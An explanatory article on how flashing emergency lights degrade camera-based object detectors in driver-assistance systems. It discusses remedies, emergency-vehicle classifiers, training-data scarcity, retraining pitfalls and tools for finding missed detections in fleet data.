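Lens flare occurs when strong light enters a camera and scatters off the lens surfaces, coatings or iris (*SLCFormer*, 2025). When an emergency light flashes at night, flare spreads over the image around the lamp, tinting the emergency vehicle's bodywork blue or red and reducing the contrast of its outline. The vehicle then looks less like the cars in the detector's training images, so the detector's confidence score drops. If the score falls below the threshold, the detector stops reporting the vehicle to the planner. When the lamp goes dark, the flare disappears and the score recovers.

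To check the effect on colour, the team compared two frames from the Tesla's camera. SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on, and the car's colours clearly differed between the frames. A detector would miss a car scoring 0.03 at any usable threshold. This single pair of frames shows how far a score can fall, but it doesn't establish the typical drop.

The team's best evidence that the lights cause the swings in confidence is that both have the same frequency. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, showed a peak at about 1.3 Hz, or one cycle every 0.77 seconds, in all four detectors' confidence scores from the Azdome footage. The peak was absent while the lights were off. The researchers then pointed a photodiode, which converts light into voltage, at the emergency lights and found the same 1.3 Hz peak. Random camera noise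 would not produce that match, but the match doesn't prove that flare is the only cause, because a camera that adjusted its exposure after each flash would produce the same rhythm.

### Darkness, distance and camera settings

To test the effect of darkness, the team placed a smartphone five metres from a Ford Fiesta with emergency lights on its roof and recorded ten videos, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, the scores stayed high even in the dark, so the drop comes from the combination of flashing lights and darkness.

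A score of 0.59 would pass a threshold of 0.5, so with that phone, car and detector, the planner would have kept receiving detections of the Fiesta throughout. The effect is much weaker here than in the Tesla frames, so a single figure for the drop in confidence across the PaniCar experiments would be misleading.

By contrast, darkness helps a detector trained to find the lights themselves. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports detection rates above 91% by day and above 99% at night, when the lamps stand out more.

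The team also varied the distance to the car from 3 to 30 metres. Scores were highest at 10 metres. Closer in, the lights saturated the image, and further away the flare covered the car, which filled only 0.9% of the frame at 30 metres. In the worst frames at both 3 and 30 metres, Faster R-CNN did not detect the car at all.

A slower shutter made the swings in detector confidence larger, and a higher ISO (the camera's sensitivity) made them smaller. These opposite effects are puzzling because both changes normally brighten an image. Raising the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference. The effect also appeared with four cars of different colours, from five viewing angles, and with blue, yellow and red lights.

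### Missed vehicles and false alarms

To measure how often a detector would fail to detect the car, the team used two sets of emergency lights, one blue and the other red and blue, each with seven flash patterns. They recorded each pattern for 30 seconds with the Azdome camera and counted the frames in which the detector's confidence for the car was above a given threshold.

With Faster R-CNN, the blue lights did little harm, and the car's score passed 0.9 in 90% of frames. With the red and blue lights, 20% of the scores were below 0.4, so a system with a threshold of 0.4 would miss the car in one frame out of five. Colour alone probably does not explain the difference, because the single-colour lights had all produced similar swings in confidence. The brightness of the lamps or the timing of the flashes may matter more.

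Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed frames, but it would also make the detector report more objects that do not exist. The team measured only the missed frames. Suppose, for illustration, that a lower threshold adds one false object in every 10,000 frames. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so the car would report about 11 more false objects an hour. If even one of them made the car brake hard on a motorway, it could cause a crash.

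Carmakers can choose how confident the system must be in a detection before the car reacts. Ben-Gurion University gives the example of a car that brakes hard for a toddler-shaped cardboard box because its maker has tuned it to react to low-confidence detections. A car tuned to react only when the system is very confident might fail to brake for a real vehicle.

### Whether tracking helps

A car's tracker links detections over time, so the car does not have to rely on single frames. The team tested three trackers (OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack) with Faster R-CNN on the Azdome footage. The confidence score fluctuated just as it had without a tracker, and the team concluded that tracking does not make up for the lost detections.

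That conclusion seems too strong. The team's graphs show confidence scores, but the planner's response depends on whether the vehicle's track survives a dip in confidence. A tracker can keep a vehicle on its list for several frames without a new detection, and production systems may do so for longer than these three trackers.

The 20% loss under the red and blue lights can be used to estimate how long a gap in detection a tracker would have to bridge. If the video ran at 30 frames a second and the lights flashed at 1.3 Hz, as the blue ones did, each cycle would last about 23 frames. If all the losses in a cycle were consecutive, the detector would miss the car for about five frames, or 0.15 seconds, and then be able to detect it for the next 18.

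If the losses were instead scattered at random, software that waited for five detections in a row before accepting an object would need about ten frames on average. That would take about a third of a second, compared with a sixth of a second if the detector never missed. In either case, a system that combined frames sensibly would lose little time. Deeper or longer dips would be more serious, and may well occur with other detectors or at greater distances.

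### Removing the flare

An obvious remedy is to remove the flare from the image before it reaches the detector. The team tried four existing methods for doing this on real footage of emergency vehicles from YouTube. Two of them, HTNN and ILFR, are neural networks. The other two, Flare7K and Flare7K++, are named after the datasets used to train them. The Flare7K dataset consists of synthetic flare images, and Flare7K++ adds 962 recorded ones.

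The table shows the processing time each method adds on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and each detector's average confidence score when the method is used.

| Flare removal | Added time per frame | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| HTNN | 18.6 ms | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Flare7K | 69.6 ms | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Flare7K++ | 69.8 ms | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ILFR | 167.4 ms | 0.44 | 0.50 |

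At 30 frames a second, the system has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, so three of the four methods are too slow even before the detector runs. HTNN is faster, and on the RTX 6000, a second card the team tested, it took 12.3 milliseconds, which would leave time for YOLOv3.

The bigger problem is that none of the methods helped much. A picture that looks cleaner to a person is not necessarily easier for a detector. Faster R-CNN did worse with every method than with none, and YOLOv3 gained at most 0.01.

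Newer flare-removal methods may do better. *FlareX* (2025) shows examples in which a detector misses bicycles and motorcycles under flare and finds them once the flare is removed. *SLCFormer* reports removing flare better than most existing methods on synthetic and real images. Neither result shows how a detector would perform on a flashing police car in real time.

### Caracetamol

The team's own remedy is Caracetamol, named after "car" and the painkiller paracetamol. It processes each frame in four steps:

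1. A small neural network removes the flare from the image.
2. A fine-tuned copy of the detector, which has had extra training on images with emergency lights, searches the cleaned image.
3. The original detector searches the untouched image.
4. A combiner merges the two sets of detections.

The third step preserves every detection the car would have made without Caracetamol. If fine-tuning makes the model better at detecting police cars but worse at detecting cyclists, the car still detects the cyclists it would have detected before. False alarms can still increase, because the combiner can also pass on false detections from the fine-tuned copy.

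The team found few night-time training images of vehicles with their emergency lights on. It therefore took about 27,500 night-time images from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving scenes, and used a short script to add red or blue glare at random positions. It also made a second version of the dataset, using a neural network to add more realistic flare. The simpler script gave better results for all three detectors the team tried to improve.

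The next table shows how often the detectors gave a score above 0.5 on the YouTube test footage. The fine-tuned copies in the table were trained further on the images from the script.

| Detector | Original | Flare removal only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 51% | 46% | 89% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| SSD | 47% | 39% | 27% | 56% |

Flare removal alone made YOLOv3 and SSD slightly worse and left Faster R-CNN unchanged. Fine-tuning produced almost all of Faster R-CNN's improvement, raising its average score from 0.63 to 0.80, and adding flare removal brought it to 0.81. This suggests that the flare often leaves enough of the car in the image for a detector to recognise it, and that the original model lacked suitable training examples. YOLOv3 needed both fine-tuning and flare removal, which together raised its average from 0.50 to 0.71 and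 its lowest score from 0.18 to 0.59. Fine-tuning alone made SSD worse, and even with both, 44% of its scores were at or below 0.5.

The team's main figures, an average confidence gain of 0.20 and a rise of 0.33 in the lowest score, cover only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Including SSD lowers the average gain to about 0.15.

The benefit also depends on the threshold. With Caracetamol's flare removal and fine-tuning, every YOLOv3 score was above 0.5, but only 7% were above 0.8, down from 24% for the original detector. A maker that used a threshold of 0.8 would gain nothing from the modified detector and would have to rely on the original one running alongside it.

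Flare removal took 5 milliseconds on the RTX 3090. Flare removal and one fine-tuned detector together ran at 38 frames a second with YOLOv3 and 27 with Faster R-CNN on that card, and at 50 and 33 on the RTX 6000. These rates leave out the original detector. Running both copies of YOLOv3 one after the other on the same card would lower the rate to about 21 frames a second on the RTX 3090 and 28 on the RTX 6000. A car with enough spare computing power could run the two copies in parallel.

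The team did not report false-alarm rates for Caracetamol, so some of the gain could come from a detector that gives higher scores to everything. The YouTube collection supplied both the test footage and about 1,000 images for training the flare remover, so the test is fair only if the team kept the training and test videos separate.

In an earlier design, Feldman and colleagues used a classifier to check for flashing lights, followed by a set of specially trained detectors. They reported a gain of 0.21 across YOLO, Faster R-CNN and SSD.

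### Whether PaniCar explains the Tesla crashes

The fault in these experiments is in perception, because the detector fails to detect a car in plain view. None of the tests involved a moving car under automated control, so they provide no evidence about prediction or planning.

Two facts fit the idea that flashing lights contributed to the Tesla crashes. Most of the first 11 happened after dark, and the collision warnings usually came just before impact, as they would if the car had detected the obstacle late. In *Watch Tesla Model X On Autopilot Crash*, Kothari (2023) reports that experts who spoke to The Wall Street Journal about the crash in Montgomery County, Texas, thought the police car's strobing lights might have produced a hazy image that the software did not recognise.

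Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED that the type of vehicle could not be the cause, because police cars, ambulances and fire engines have different shapes and sizes. Their lights are therefore a plausible cause, but these vehicles also regularly stop in live lanes, so a car that is bad at detecting any stationary vehicle would hit them too.

PaniCar has a harder time explaining how long the failures lasted. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the team's test with red and blue lights, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence score of 0.4 or more in 80% of frames. Intermittent drops like these might delay detection by a fraction of a second, but they would not hide a police car for most of eight seconds. PaniCar could be the main cause only if the effect were much stronger in Tesla's system or at longer range.

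The team tested distances only up to 30 metres, which a car at 65 mph covers in about a second. To prevent a crash, the detector would need to recognise the emergency vehicle from much further away, where it is smaller in the image but its lights are still bright. Scores were already falling between 10 and 30 metres, so the effect may get worse with distance, but nobody has published measurements at longer range.

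The choice of detectors also limits what the experiments can show about the Tesla crashes. The researchers used general-purpose models trained on a public collection of everyday photographs, while a carmaker can train its model on its own driving footage. Tesla's thresholds and the way Autopilot combined frames at the time are not public. The researchers also had no access to the crash videos or to the detectors' output in those crashes.

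The 2019 Model X in the Texas crash had radar as well as cameras, Kothari notes, and flashing lights do not affect radar. Driver-assistance systems have often ignored radar echoes from stationary objects, because signs and bridges produce them too, and this may be why the radar did not help. If so, the crash depended on weaknesses in both the camera and radar systems, and better handling of flare would have fixed only the first.

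Feldman and colleagues say on their website that they do not know whether the effect caused the 16 crashes. PaniCar may have contributed to the night-time crashes, but the evidence that it was the main cause is weak. Tesla could test this directly by running the software versions from the crashes on footage of parked emergency vehicles with their lights on and off.

### Responses and later work

The team reported its findings to NHTSA, Tesla and the five dashcam makers. Lucia Sanchez, an NHTSA spokesperson, told WIRED that the agency knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". She did not name a maker or say that the lights were the cause. Tesla and the dashcam makers did not respond to WIRED.

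NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation before the first version of the study appeared, and its closing analysis did not identify flashing lights as a cause of the crashes.

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved in the study, told WIRED that the research appeared "sound". He compared the effect to a person being dazzled. Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at MIT, said that carmakers need repeatable testing to find blind spots like this.

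No independent replication of the PaniCar experiments appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026), the closest later work, concerns a different stage. It found that pulsed light can spoil the image from a camera, including a driver-assistance camera, before any detector processes it.

Tests of production cars have found a related weakness with reflective clothing rather than flashing lights. *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (Smith, 2025) describes night tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit dummies with reflective strips without slowing, although both had at least slowed for a dummy in black. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every test except one, in which the dummy wore reflective clothing.

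The German motoring club ADAC found much the same in six newer cars, including a Tesla Model Y, according to Fakti.bg's *ADAC*. All six avoided an adult dummy in a simple warning vest at night. When the dummy wore standard reflective workwear of the kind police and rescue workers use, almost all of them detected it too late or could not brake in time. Unlike the PaniCar experiments, these tests measured whole cars on a track, and they show that clothing meant to make a person conspicuous can make a production system fail. ADAC suspects the software's classification of road users more than the sensors, and believes updates could improve many of the cars.

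## Teaching a model to recognise active emergency vehicles

The PaniCar team improved two of its three detectors by training them further on images with emergency lights. A company that wants to do the same for its fleet needs recordings of real emergency vehicles, accurate labels, and a way to retrain the model without making it worse at what it already does well. Fan and colleagues published a full account of one attempt, the classifier they built at Aurora in 2022.

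### Aurora's classifier of 2022

Earlier systems ignored whether an emergency vehicle's lights were flashing. Researchers trained them on general image collections, CCTV footage or YouTube channels devoted to emergency vehicles. Those channels show emergency vehicles far more often than they appear on real roads, and usually close to the camera. Fan and colleagues instead used recordings from Aurora's own fleet. These contained about 12,000 vehicles, each followed for up to 25 seconds, and 81% of the recordings were from daytime.

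Annotators watched a short video of each vehicle and labelled it as a police car, an ambulance, a fire engine or none of these. For each emergency vehicle, they also labelled every frame with whether the vehicle was active and whether any lamp was lit at that instant. A person can judge whether a vehicle is active only by looking at the neighbouring frames too.

The classifier was trained on labels for whether the lamps were lit in each frame, so a frame of an active police car with its lamps off between flashes counted as a negative example. The network could therefore classify each image on its own, while the smoother, which combines up to 25 outputs, handled the timing of the flashes. The network was ResNet-18, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The whole system took less than 10 milliseconds on average, even with hundreds of vehicles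 in view.

The team measured precision, which is the share of positive outputs that are correct, and the detection rate, which is the share of true cases that the system catches. Engineers call the detection rate "recall", which is unrelated to a safety recall. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

Varying the boxes around active vehicles in the training data raised the best F1 score by 3.1%. Adding newly mined recordings, which nearly doubled the number of vehicles, increased the gain to 5.7%. With the detection rate held at 80%, precision rose by 10.4%. These gains are all relative to a baseline that Aurora did not publish. A 10.4% rise could take precision from 0.70 to 0.77 or from 0.85 to 0.94, so readers cannot compare the classifier with later systems.

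The data also contain only about 400 emergency vehicles, 3.4% of the total of 12,000. Roughly 330 were police cars, 55 were fire engines and 27 were ambulances, so the results are mostly about police cars. The team set aside a quarter of the recordings for testing, which would put about seven ambulances in the test set.

### Combining frames

Fan and colleagues compared several settings of the smoother with the loosest one, which reports a vehicle as active if any stored output is positive. Requiring more than half of the stored outputs to be positive raised precision by 9.9% and lowered the detection rate by only 0.5%. Requiring more than 70% lowered the detection rate by 20%. Every lamp was dark in 8.2% of active frames, which can't explain most of that loss. The classifier probably also missed many frames in which a lamp was lit, perhaps because the vehicle was small or blurred.

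An invented example shows why combining frames works. Suppose that the classifier gives a positive output with probability 0.36 for each frame of an active emergency vehicle and 0.02 for each frame of an ordinary one. The system reports a vehicle as active if at least three frames in ten are positive. For the emergency vehicle, the probability of a report is one minus the probabilities of zero, one and two positives:

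1 − 0.64¹⁰ − 10 × 0.36 × 0.64⁹ − 45 × 0.36² × 0.64⁸ ≈ 0.76.

The same sum for the ordinary vehicle gives about 0.0009, or 0.09%. The next table shows what happens with other rules.

| Positives required in ten frames | Active vehicles reported | Ordinary vehicles reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 76% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 51% | 0.003% |

At Aurora's ratio of 28 ordinary vehicles to each emergency vehicle, only 39% of the positive frames would come from emergency vehicles. Under the three-in-ten rule, 97% of the vehicles reported as active would be emergency vehicles.

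The calculation assumes that the frames are independent, meaning the output for one gives no information about the next. Feldman and colleagues found that the scores follow the rhythm of the flashing lights, which breaks this assumption.

The rule can work better when the lamps flash at a regular rhythm. Suppose the lamps flash at 1.3 Hz, the camera takes ten frames a second, and the positives come in one block that fills 36% of each cycle. Any ten frames then cover a whole cycle, and the rule catches the vehicle about 91% of the time.

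Errors do more damage when their cause persists from frame to frame. The average of 0.36 might come from 40% of vehicles being close enough to give a positive in nine frames out of ten and the other 60% being too far away to give any. The rule would then catch 40% of the vehicles instead of 76%. The 0.02 might come from one ordinary vehicle in 50, such as a road-works truck with a flashing beacon, giving a positive in every frame. The false-alarm rate would then stay at 2%, more than 20 times the calculated figure. Aurora's difficult cases included such construction vehicles, and the classifier has to learn to reject them because smoothing will not filter them out.

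### Why labelled examples are scarce

Emergency vehicles don't look alike, which makes their rarity a bigger problem. Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026), in *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, point out that the vehicles' appearance varies between countries and even neighbouring towns. Police, fire and ambulance services use different vehicles too. A model therefore needs examples of each service in each region, some with the lamps dark. Aurora's 8.2% may be low for vehicles with fewer lamps, since a single rotating beacon faces away from the camera for much of each turn.

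Public driving datasets contain very few examples of emergency vehicles. One of the most widely used, nuScenes, has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its annotation table, reproduced in the data card *NuScenes Dataset*, lists 49 boxes around ambulances and 638 around police vehicles out of 1,166,187 boxes in total, or about one in 1,700. There is no class for fire engines, and the vehicle attributes record only whether a vehicle is moving, stopped or parked.

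The number of separate vehicles is much smaller than the number of boxes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators labelled two frames a second, so an ambulance in view for a whole scene produces about 40 boxes. The 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two ambulances, and the 638 police boxes from as few as 16 vehicles.

The standard nuScenes detection test leaves out emergency vehicles. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that the dataset's creators merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which excluded ambulances and police vehicles. A detector can therefore rank first on the test even if no one has tested it on an emergency vehicle.

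Other driving datasets help little. The 28 fine-grained categories Waymo lists for the camera images in its open dataset include car, bus, truck and trailer, but none for emergency vehicles. *Mixed Signals* (2025) has a single class for ambulances, fire engines and police cars, so a model trained on its labels can't learn to tell them apart.

Recordings of sirens are easier to find. Google's *Emergency vehicle*, a page about its AudioSet collection of YouTube clips, reports 5,730 clips of emergency vehicle sounds, totalling 15.8 hours. The labels are less reliable for particular types of vehicle. *Ambulance (siren)* reports 1,939 clips, but only six of the nine that Google checked were labelled correctly.

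### Newer detectors, sirens and language models

In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on the nuScenes classes that the standard test omits. Their updated comparison includes detectors from 2026. Their best system, which combines CenterPoint, a lidar detector, with Co-DINO, a camera-image detector, had an average precision of 88.5 out of 100 for cars and 28.0 for emergency vehicles. CMT, a single network trained on both sensors, did equally well on cars but scored only 6.9 on emergency vehicles.

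The weak point was classifying objects. When the team replaced Co-DINO's output with perfect labels for the images, average precision for the rarest classes as a group rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The lidar detector was already locating most of these objects. When an earlier version of the system detected an emergency vehicle but misclassified it, it usually labelled the vehicle as a car.

Emergency vehicles vary in appearance, so Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues look only for lit blue lamps. They collected 3,049 images from YouTube videos of emergency vehicles in six European countries and drew 10,437 boxes around the lamps. They modified an existing detector, RT-DETR, to brighten blue and bluish-white pixels before the network processes the image. This raised the detection rate for individual lights from 82.8% to 86.4% and precision from 85.0% to 88.8%, and added 0.4 milliseconds per image.

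Raising the detection threshold made the modified detector more precise, but it missed many more lights. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 87.9% of the lights with 94.9% precision when the team counted a cluster of bulbs as found if the detector found any part of it. At 0.75, precision rose to 99.9%, but the detector found only 61% of the lights.

In road tests the system detected lights up to 70 metres away, a distance a car at 65 mph covers in about 2.4 seconds. That may be enough to warn a driver in town, but it is short for a motorway. The design also depends on local rules about lamp colour, because a detector trained only on blue lamps would be little use for detecting a fire engine with red ones.

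Published research on self-driving has made little use of sound. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) finds that sirens and shouted warnings are largely absent from perception systems that learn from data. Sound can't replace vision, because emergency crews sometimes drive with lights on and the siren off, particularly at night.

*Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (John and Dabaja, 2026) combines sound and video. Its network, AVNet, takes a ten-second clip and compares one small image from each second with the sound from that second. If the sound or video is missing, the network uses a learned placeholder, so a car with a blocked camera could still use its microphone.

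AVNet was trained partly by distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs. A sound-only network might rate a clip as 72% police car and 15% ambulance. By copying those numbers, AVNet learns that the two sirens are similar, which it could not learn from the label "police car" alone.

Using sound and video together, AVNet correctly classified 66.6% of 281 test clips as ambulance, fire engine, police car or ordinary road noise, compared with about 56% using sound alone and 52% using video alone. The gain was largest for ambulances, at 29.5 percentage points, but that is only 18 of 61 clips. John and Dabaja picked the best version of the network by its score on the test clips, so 66.6% is probably somewhat too high.

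The combination clearly helps, but the system is far from ready for use in a car. One image a second is too few to follow a flashing lamp, and a car at 30 mph travels about 134 metres during a ten-second clip.

Vision-language models are a natural candidate for this task because their training images are far more varied than those in any driving dataset. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of one on active emergency vehicles. The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who also tried GroundingDINO, a detector trained on images paired with text. It scored 24.7 on emergency vehicles when combined with CenterPoint, slightly below Co-DINO's 28.0.

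Recognising the vehicle would also not be enough. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios, including accidents, road closures and construction zones. Its main finding is in the title. A reasoning model might describe an ambulance correctly and still choose a path that doesn't account for it, which would be a planning failure.

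### Retraining step by step

Retraining begins with mining, which means searching recordings for rare cases. A team can't label everything, so software picks out likely candidates and people check them. For a Waymo dataset of unusual driving scenes, *WOD-E2E* (2025) reports that the automatic filter kept 6,888 miles of driving, or 0.1% of the total. Reviewers then rejected about 70% of what the filter kept.

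There are several ways to choose candidates. The makers of nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, chose about three-quarters of its 93,000 labelled images because a detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes and bad conditions. They picked the rest at random so that the dataset would still represent ordinary driving, as Fong and colleagues explain. Aurora's team searched new recordings for anything that its classifier had called an active emergency vehicle, rightly or wrongly. This search finds useful false alarms, but it can't find a vehicle that the classifier missed in every frame.

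Next, people label the candidates, and they need precise rules. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues told annotators to box only the bright part of a lamp and to use separate boxes when the background showed between two bulbs. Flashing lights also need frequent labels, because two labels a second, as in nuScenes, would not capture a lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second.

A team can then supplement its real examples with synthetic ones. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues distorted their YouTube images to match the fisheye cameras on their car, while Feldman and colleagues added artificial glare to night-time scenes. Fan and colleagues made smaller changes. They measured how the boxes around vehicles varied in the training data and drew new boxes from the same range, so that the altered examples stayed realistic. Another method, CBGS, pastes rare objects from one lidar scene into another and repeats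 the scenes that contain them. The copies don't show the model any new vehicles, though, and Ma and colleagues note that the method works well for moderately rare classes such as bicycles but gives little improvement for classes with only a few examples.

Reweighting makes the rare examples count more during training. The team at Aurora sampled positive examples at twice their normal rate and kept a fifth of the negatives. If frames follow the same proportions as vehicles, this changed the mix from one positive for every 35 negatives to one for every 3.5.

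The team also used focal loss, a training formula that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. In a common version, the weight is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A car with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and a police car with p = 0.5 gets 0.25, or 25 times as much. Both techniques can raise the scores for rare classes, so engineers should set the detection threshold on data with a realistic mix of traffic.

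The team then needs to test the retrained model on recordings not used in training. It should keep all the frames of any one vehicle in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a model could pass by memorising them. The test set must also be large enough, since showing with 95% confidence that a model catches at least 99% of ambulances takes about 300 independent ambulances with no misses. With Aurora's seven or so, one miss would change the detection rate by about 14 percentage points.

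Finally, the team checks every other class, since improving accuracy on rare objects can reduce it on common ones. Ma and colleagues found that some ways of combining scores for broad and narrow classes raised accuracy for the rarest objects but lowered it for the most common. Aurora's design limits this risk because the classifier is separate from the detector and tracker that supply it with vehicles, so retraining it can change which vehicles the truck treats as active but can't make the detector miss a cyclist.

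### Losing cases the old model got right

A retrained model can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such a case a negative flip and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model is right in 900 of 1,000 encounters, and the new one corrects 50 of its errors but gets 20 wrong that the old model got right. The new model is then right in 930 encounters, so its accuracy is three percentage points higher, and its negative flip rate is 2%.

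Flips happen because training lowers the total error without protecting any particular example, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains. Retraining shifts the boundary between classes, and the cases closest to it are the most likely to change class. A police car that scored 0.52 in rain might score 0.48 after the update, below a threshold of 0.5.

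When Ma and colleagues added Co-DINO to CenterPoint, a lidar detector, average precision on nearby emergency vehicles rose from 18.9 to 43.1, but on distant ones it fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The loss is small because CenterPoint was already almost useless at that range. The overall score still improved by a large amount, so it hides the loss on distant vehicles.

A starker example comes from two models, neither of which is an update of the other. DeepInteraction, which uses cameras and lidar, averaged 43.7 across all classes, against 39.2 for CenterPoint. On emergency vehicles it scored 1.5, against CenterPoint's 10.3. A company that switched from CenterPoint to DeepInteraction because of its higher average would have lost most of its ability to recognise emergency vehicles.

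Retraining on relevant data doesn't always help either. In the PaniCar experiments, fine-tuning alone made SSD worse. None of these results includes a count of the individual examples that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and Fan and colleagues did not publish one for Aurora. They show examples that the baseline got wrong and the retrained classifier got right, but don't say how many the baseline got right and the retrained classifier got wrong.

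Several training methods aim to reduce flips. Positive-congruent training teaches the new model to agree with the old one where the old one was right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new classes, such as splitting "emergency vehicle" into three types. Its method aims to keep the old classes as far from the decision boundary as they were before. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) addresses the situation closest to Aurora's, in which a team keeps retraining on newly selected and labelled data. These are general methods for classifiers, and it is unclear how well they would work on a fleet's perception model.

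A simpler safeguard is to keep a fixed set of encounters that the old model handled correctly, run every new version on it, and have an engineer review each encounter the new version gets wrong. The team should calculate the negative flip rate separately for each class. In a test with 10,000 vehicles, of which 340 are emergency vehicles, 20 negative flips give an overall rate of 0.2%. If all 20 are emergency vehicles, the rate for that class is about 6%.

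## Finding missed emergency vehicles in fleet data

Engineers can retrain and test a model only on encounters they know about. When a car fails to detect an emergency vehicle, its log looks the same as if the road were empty. Crashes reveal few of these errors, because cars don't hit most of the emergency vehicles they fail to detect, and Tesla's telemetry missed some of the crashes that did happen.

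Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 emergency vehicles and detects 980. Its logs contain 980 encounters and no recorded misses. To find the other 20, engineers need a second source of evidence, preferably one that rarely fails on the same vehicles as the perception model.

### Vehicles that flicker in and out

The easiest second source to use is the same detector's output a moment earlier or later. If the detector detects a parked fire engine, loses it for a fifth of a second and then detects it again, with nothing in the way, it was wrong in between.

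Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such checks into short programs called model assertions. An assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, which is zero if it finds no problem. It needs no human labels, so it can run on any recording a fleet uploads.

For the flicker rule, an engineer chooses a time T, and an object may then change between detected and undetected at most once in any T seconds. A vehicle may come into view, but it may not come into view, vanish and return. In Python, a simple version for one tracked vehicle could look like this:

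```
def flicker(frames, T=1.0):
    # frames: (time in seconds, detected?) for one vehicle
    missed, gap, last_seen = 0, 0, None
    for time, detected in frames:
        if detected:
            if last_seen is not None and time - last_seen < T:
                missed += gap
            gap, last_seen = 0, time
        else:
            gap += 1
    return missed
```

Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the detector reports a fire engine at 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, misses it at 0.3 and 0.4, and reports it again at 0.5. The gap between detections is 0.3 seconds, which is less than T, so the function returns 2, the number of missed frames. In the PaniCar recordings, the confidence scores rose and fell every 0.77 seconds, so a T of one second would be long enough to include a gap between flashes. A lorry passing in front of the fire engine can cause the same kind of gap, so an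 engineer would need to exclude such cases.

If the detector never reports the fire engine, the function returns 0. The assertion finds only vehicles that the detector caught at least twice.

Kang and colleagues tested the flicker rule on night-time street video using SSD, one of the detectors in the PaniCar experiments. They checked 50 random alarms by hand and found that 96% were real detector errors. The figure was 88% for a second rule, which flags objects that appear only briefly, and 100% for a third, which flags three vehicles that overlap implausibly. Some of the errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all the detector's outputs, so a search for low scores would have missed them. The team did not measure what share of all errors the rules caught.

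An assertion can also generate a correction, such as filling a gap with the vehicle's average position in the neighbouring frames. The team trained SSD on 1,000 frames corrected this way, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule. SSD's mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without new human labels.

Automatic correction is riskier for a vehicle's type. If the type changes during a track, the team's software by default replaces the less common labels with the most common one. If the detector labels a fire engine as a truck in 40 frames and as a fire engine in ten, the software would change all 50 labels to truck, and retraining on them would reinforce the error.

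### Learning what a real track looks like

Somebody has to think of each assertion and write it. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, used existing labels to learn what real objects look like instead. They built a system called Fixy, mainly to find objects that human labellers had overlooked. It works in four steps:

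1. It links boxes that overlap, both between sources in the same frame and from one frame to the next, to form tracks.
2. It uses existing labels to estimate how likely each value of a feature is, such as the volume of a truck or its speed.
3. It sets aside every track that contains a human label, which leaves the objects that only a lidar detector reported.
4. It scores each remaining track by averaging the logarithms of its likelihoods, then ranks the tracks for a human auditor.

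In the team's example, the detector reports an unlabelled truck in two frames. The two volumes have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and the speed has a likelihood of 0.21. The score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17.

A false detection that changed from car-sized to bus-sized between frames would score lower. Averaging makes long and short tracks comparable.

The team tested Fixy on 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset and 13 from its own, both annotated by professional labelling companies. In one 15-second scene that the team searched exhaustively, the labellers had missed 24 objects, and Fixy placed 18 of them among its top ten candidates for each class. Fixy also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that both the labellers and an internal audit had missed. On the Lyft scenes, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with 39% for the better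 of two versions of an older hand-written assertion.

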